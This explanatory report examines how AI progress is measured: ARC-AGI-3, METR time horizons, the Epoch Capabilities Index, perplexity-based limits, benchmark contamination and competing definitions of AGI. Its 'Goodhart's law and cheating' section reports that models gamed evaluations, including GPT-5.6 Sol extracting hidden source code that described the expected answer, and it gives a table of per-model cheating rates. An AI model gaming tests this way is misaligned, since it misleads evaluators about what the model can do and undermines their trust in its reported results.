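Astra's notes are the best direct evidence that it learns the games as it plays. It invented a compact notation for each game that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

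A system could also do well because it had practised on many similar games. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of the colours, though nobody had told it the numbering or mentioned ARC-AGI.

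ARC-AGI-3 was meant to keep systems from preparing for its secret games by practicing on the public ones. Only 25 games were published, as a demonstration, and the secret ones are harder and different in kind. Games were also compared in pairs. Two games counted as too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Nobody outside the companies knows what their models trained on, so the scores alone cannot settle the matter. They do show that success on the puzzles is a poor guide to success on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 72.4% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, while Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Some of the gap between them on ARC-AGI-3 could come from the harness. *PotARCin* (2026) takes another approach and tests whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the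 same rule in closely related tasks.

The two explanations are also compatible. A model that has practised on thousands of games may have learned how to learn games, much as a person who has played many games picks up a new one quickly. Astra's results are strong evidence of that ability within small games with fixed rules. They don't cleanly measure intelligence as Chollet defines it, because his definition discounts prior knowledge and experience, while the score counts only the actions taken in the game. Astra started with far more knowledge than the test assumes, and Chollet's 2019 rule should have excluded Astra for that reason.

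### The 2026 contest and Chollet's changing expectations

ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest for open-source systems that work without internet access on limited hardware. It announced the 2026 results on December 4. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% target on ARC-AGI-2 and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody won its $700,000 grand prize.

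In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the target on ARC-AGI-2 was mainly a matter of engineering, but that reaching it efficiently still required fundamental science and new ideas. These results contradict the second claim, since four teams reached the target within the contest's hardware limits less than a year later. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards, and attributes these scores to many complementary choices, with no single decisive component.

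Frieder's system uses an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and learns each ARC-AGI-3 game only through its context and its own files, where it records confirmed rules and rejected guesses. So open models can score well above single digits with suitable software around them. But this software was made for the benchmark and might not help with anything else.

Some of Chollet's other expectations were more accurate. In December 2024 he suggested that ARC-AGI-2 might keep o3 below 30%, and the released version of o3 scored far below that. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". By December, according to Faisal, ARC Prize was citing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once people have formalised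 them. ARC Prize still considers AI to be missing the ability to invent.

ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is not true of most work. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require new ideas.

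That may depart from Chollet's own criterion. In 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Most people rarely have a genuinely new idea, so ARC-AGI-4 may be hard for them too. If it is, a low score would not show that AI falls short of ordinary human intelligence.

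## Benchmark trends, task length and other measures of the rate of progress

A benchmark can no longer measure progress once the best models score close to 100% on it. ARC-AGI-3 reached that point less than six months after its launch. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has also reached that point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on it. To follow progress for several years, researchers need a scale that outlasts any single test. Two well-known scales are METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI's ability as an amount of human working time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

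### How METR measures the time horizon

An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Nguyen and Fithian explain the four steps of the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

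1. METR collects tasks that a program can mark automatically. Its January 2026 suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure.
3. The AI attempts each task several times.
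4. METR fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the length:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, so *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task length doubles.

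Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to determine the curve of reliability against task length, which also gives a horizon at 99%.

1. At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and ln 1 = 0. At 80%, they are 4 to 1, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39.
2. Getting from 12 hours to 70 minutes takes 3.36 halvings. Each halving therefore adds 1.39 / 3.36 ≈ 0.41, which is β.
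3. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, and ln 99 ≈ 4.60. That takes 4.60 / 0.41 ≈ 11 halvings.
4. Halving 12 hours 11 times leaves about 20 seconds.

Huxiu's figures may be for an older model. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was also about 12 hours, and in May METR gave a preview of Mythos an 80% horizon of more than three hours. The arithmetic is the same for any model.

METR does not publish 99% horizons, so the 20-second figure is an extrapolation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

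A time horizon also doesn't mean that the AI fails at random on longer tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knows which tasks the AI can do could rely on it for much more than 20 seconds of work.

### The latest horizons

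| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The last row comes from press coverage of METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a task length of one working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is shorter than earlier estimates.

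| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the change in the estimated doubling time comes from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, METR (2026) estimated 165 days with its old task suite and 131 days with the one it introduced in January.

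The levels are much less certain than they look in the table. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks, and that many of the figures for how long those tasks take humans were guesses. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite includes much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates.

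Cotra still took the result as evidence that she had been too cautious. In January she had predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached about half of that within weeks.

Horizons are much shorter when models have to answer without a chain of thought. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* combined 43 benchmarks and found that models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. That horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two trends are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the recent growth depends on models working through many steps in sequence.

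### Criticisms of the task sample

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the common reading of METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. METR agrees that the chart doesn't show this, for three reasons.

- **Context.** The professionals who supply the human times have never seen the task before. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knows the project might need much less time.
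- **Subject.** METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software. METR found similar exponential trends elsewhere, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.
- **Messiness.** Most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't mark. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success rate fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

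These concessions leave the doubling time as the most useful result, and it has held up well to reanalysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time too.

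Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AIs. Difficulty rose steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes look more impressive than it was, but doesn't affect the growth from hours to days.

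### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI avoids human times altogether. Its index uses item-response theory, a statistical method that can compare students who have sat different examinations. The method estimates each model's ability *C* and each benchmark's difficulty *D* together, from all the available scores. In its usual form, with *s* for how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, it is:

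ln(score / (1 − score)) = *s* · (*C* − *D*)

Suppose there are three benchmarks, all with *s* = 1.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | not tested | 88% | 50% |

A score of 50% makes the left side 0, so A's ability equals Medium's difficulty, and B's ability equals Hard's difficulty. A score of 88% makes the left side about 2, so B's ability is about 2 units above Medium's difficulty, and therefore above A's ability. The formula predicts that A would score about 12% on Hard. Overlaps like this let Epoch compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if no single test would suit both.

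Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. So a two-point difference in the index can depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

The index is more useful for its slope. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. The index, METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, but the fourth measure did not.

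METR looked for a similar change at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its AECI benchmark have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

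Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such slope has a clear meaning. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that one point on a capability index is the same amount of improvement at 120 as at 160. Stretching part of the index would leave every model in the same order but could turn steady progress into acceleration, or the reverse. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found is one such distortion. A claim that general ability is growing 1.9 times as fast therefore requires evidence that the units are equal, while rankings and predictions that the next model will pass a particular test do not.

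### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or equivalently 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A model that always gave equal probability to seven tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 7. Chinchilla's perplexity is about 7.2, according to the corrected scaling law.

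On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

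Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it improves smoothly with scale, needs no specially written tasks, and can separate two models that both score 100% on a benchmark. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling law and is now at Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limits would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

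Kaplan's objections are strong. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's ability to solve problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system. The measure could also be very easy to game. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and a company lowers that to 0.6, the token's contribution to perplexity rises from 1.1 to 1.7. The correct token is still the model's first choice, so the answers need not change. An inspector could catch that trick by rescaling the probabilities, but they would have to anticipate other tricks.

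Comparing different companies' models by perplexity also requires the same test text and a common unit. Models divide text into tokens differently, so perplexity per token is not comparable between them, but bits per character would be. The text must also be new to the models, since a model can predict very well any passage it has memorised. With these precautions, perplexity remains a good measure of progress in pretraining, but it is a poor guide to the limits of what the finished system can do.

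### Faulty tests and contamination

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high benchmark scores are not evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from public repositories, where a model has to fix a reported fault and pass the project's own tests. The best systems scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked.

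In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected working solutions.

That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only problems that were difficult for a model. But 82 faulty problems out of 500 is still 16%, so if their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer could score only about 84%. These flaws make models look worse than they are, so they don't support Landgrebe and Smith's claim that scores exaggerate ability. However, they mean that the last few points on the benchmark measured very little programming skill.

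OpenAI's other finding supports Landgrebe and Smith better. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which indicates contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. When SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built partly from private code, was released, the leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the greater difficulty explains some of the gap.

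Contamination is also hard to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies, which found no detection method that works reliably for every kind of contamination and every model. Adding more benchmarks to an index doesn't help if the same web pages have leaked many of them. METR reduces the problem by keeping some of its tasks private. However, contamination cannot explain success on ARC-AGI-3's secret games or the proof of a previously unproved conjecture. Landgrebe and Smith have shown that many scores are unreliable, but not that the models lack the abilities being tested.

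### Goodhart's law and cheating

Landgrebe and Smith see Goodhart's law as a common cause. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Companies can inflate their scores on a measure without training on its questions. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues, whom Landgrebe and Smith cite, found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

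Models can also learn to exploit a measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the time horizon it measured for Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

A little cheating can change a horizon a lot, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If an AI seems to succeed at half of 12-hour tasks, removing 16% of its successes lowers its success rate to 42%. With the slope from the earlier example and a similar rate of cheating on slightly shorter tasks, its true 50% horizon would be about 7 hours instead of 12.

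The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own cheating rates in December 2026, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. They cover 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The same models may cheat at different rates on other benchmarks. But the differences between models are large enough that a model that cheats could outscore a more capable one that doesn't if nobody reviews the scores. Time horizons remain useful if people inspect the successful runs, as METR does. Mathematical proofs in Lean need less inspection, because people only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they asked for.

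### Tests on real work

Companies can record how well AI does their own tasks instead of testing it on artificial ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines its researchers' use of coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

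Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such records contradict the trend in METR's chart. He converted Epoch's index into METR's units and compared the results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, his conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

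The comparison exaggerates the gap. METR extrapolated the 26.7 hours and never measured it. A company's researchers know their own code, so a job that takes them 12 minutes might take a METR contractor much longer. Some of the tasks they give to an AI may also be impossible. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The researchers' familiarity with their code cannot explain the slower growth as easily, because it should affect every month about equally. METR's doubling time is well supported for tasks that a program can grade, but much less so for ordinary research.

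METR's November update also included work that depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard for an employee.

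These tests are hard to contaminate, because the work is new and its owners can judge its quality. They are also slow, cover few tasks and depend on each employer's standards. Nobody has repeated them long enough to produce a trend like METR's, so although they are the measures closest to real work, they are still the least informative about the long-term rate of progress.

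## Definitions of AGI turned into scores, and the claim that it has arrived

An employer can test whether an AI does one job well enough, but a claim of AGI covers the whole range of cognitive work. Testing that claim requires deciding which abilities count, how good a system must be at each, and how to judge a system that, like current models, is excellent at most things but very bad at a few.

The history of the term does little to settle its definition. Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and security, for systems that could stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, suggested it again in 2001 as the title of a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the book's definition also required an AGI system to learn to solve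 problems that were unknown when the system was built.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to something people already measure, but leaves open whether physical work counts and whether a system has to outperform people at separate tasks or at whole occupations. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the choice between tasks and occupations moved the expected date by 69 years.

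The value of work also changes. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that it depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Automation changes it too. Human computers did arithmetic for a living in the 1930s, but machines now do it so cheaply that it hardly counts as paid work. A fair test would have to fix the list of work at some date, because otherwise automating a task would shrink the share of the economy that the task counted for.

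OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also defined AGI more crudely, as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

### DeepMind's levels

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring an AI system's performance and generality separately. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the upper performance levels, which compare a system with skilled adults.

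| Level | Standard across most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

On this scale, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while language models from about 2024 were "Emerging AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) equates most earlier ideas of AGI with the Competent level.

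The table has five grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who would use five degrees of generality instead. A related problem is that a system only has to reach a grade on "most" tasks. Read literally, this means a system that beats 95% of skilled adults at 55% of tasks, but only 5% of them at the rest, counts as an Expert AGI. The word "most" creates the same loophole in OpenAI's charter.

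### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors define AGI as an AI that thinks with at least the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". They took their ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical studies of mental tests and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

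| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
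| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list mentioned earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly; copy text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, but this accounts for only 10 of its 43 missing points. Leaving that ability out would raise its score from 57% to 63% (57 / 90).

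Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice, and that choice greatly affects the total score. The ability to work out an unfamiliar rule, which Chollet puts at the centre of intelligence, falls under on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points there, so even if Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 justified all 10, that would add only three points to the total.

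The totals on the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition are also for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are both older than Astra. People have to run and judge many of the tests by hand, which makes the score harder to fake than an automatic benchmark's but slower to update.

Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, estimates a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. For example, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text, so much of their trouble was with seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage needs a breakthrough, though perhaps only one as large as the first reasoning models. A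 model needs more than half of the points for memory storage to score above 95%.

### Whether an average is right

A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90%, the same as a system with 90% on all ten. The second system is close to a well-educated adult, while the first would forget every customer, colleague and correction. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about the first case themselves, and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. Only 100% counts as AGI, so a system with a gap can never qualify, but the average can make it look much closer to AGI than it is.

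Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a stricter total. The generalised mean of *n* scores *s₁* to *sₙ* is

Mₚ = ((*s₁*^*p* + … + *sₙ*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the weakest scores. As *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

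| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

The 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, because a product that includes a zero is zero. Fourati replaced each zero with one part in a million to keep the formulas working. With 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. The 24% is less sensitive to making the replacement smaller, since with an exact zero it would still be about 22%.

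In support of the measure, Fourati points out that 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. That agreement didn't last, as GPT-6 later scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, while a system that scores zero for memory cannot reach 40% on Fourati's measure, however good it is at everything else.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a threshold for each family of abilities instead of averaging across them. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family passes that family's threshold. This suits a definition of AGI as matching people in all abilities, but it is less useful for tracking progress, because a system could improve greatly at many abilities without moving up a level.

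How much a gap matters depends on the work and on whether the system can work around it. Forgetting everything overnight hardly matters in a job that takes an hour, but it is a serious handicap in one that takes six months. Keeping good notes can partly make up for it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard reliance on very long context windows as a "capability contortion" that hides the missing memory, whereas Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. The same agent could therefore fail on memory under the first definition and do well under the second.

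### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, published their framework in March 2026. It also has ten abilities, but the list is different. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they want evaluators to measure it separately.

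The protocol has three stages.

1. Test the system on many tasks for each ability. The tasks should be secret, varied in form and difficulty, and checked by an independent third party.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each ability, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and report the ten percentages as a profile.

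This fixes two weaknesses of the Hendrycks score. It compares systems with measured human results instead of a standard of mastery, and it doesn't combine abilities into a total, where high scores can offset low ones. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one ability is likely to struggle with some real work.

Most people would fail a standard that required being above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 2^10 = 1,024 would meet it. The real share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, with scores following a bell curve, only one person in 11 would meet it. A machine can therefore fail this standard and still have a profile that would be normal in a person.

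Burnell and colleagues did not score any real systems, and their three example profiles are hypothetical. The main obstacle is a shortage of tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities, out of ten, where the shortage was worst: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Many people consider learning the most important of the ten.

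### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later decide that AGI had arrived with this model. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He most stressed the ability to use a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse, which lets a model work with software that has no special connection for AI.

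Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) reported that he credited Astra's training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting a post that gave the number as 300,000. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot. In the first, he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, since Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI sells the model. That is a reason to want independent evidence, but it does not make the claim false. OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about the term. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

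A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, because neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold (*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). For some tests, including Turing's, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Others are meant for robots, such as Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, which requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. The society concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

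The results it did find were uneven. Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the computer use that Brockman had emphasised, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society also warned against crediting one system with another's abilities. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof. Astra formalised and verified it.

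### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus set out a test for generality in a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, leaving out robotics, and the two men agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

| Whose ability the tasks require | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters; do much the same with new novels; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
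| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who is not an expert |
| The most proficient people | With little or no human help, write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. On the money alone, the bet was worth taking for Brundage only if he was more than about 91% sure of winning. The tasks must not need ten completely separate systems, and each task may use roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges decides who wins.

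When Astra appeared, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion). The evidence since then is suggestive for some tasks, but it doesn't match the bet's wording. Learning ARC-AGI-3's small games is a step towards learning almost any video game. AI has written enormous proofs that a computer can check, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November is probably a big enough discovery, but he guided Claude, which may count as more than the "little" human help the bet allows.

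Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, which is a fair criticism of using them as a definition. Passing eight requires at least two of the four hardest, and therefore at least one Pulitzer-, Oscar- or Nobel-level achievement, which hardly any human could manage. It would be very hard to deny that a system that passed was AGI, but a system could match an ordinary adult at everything and still fail.

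### Did generality come with the first language models?

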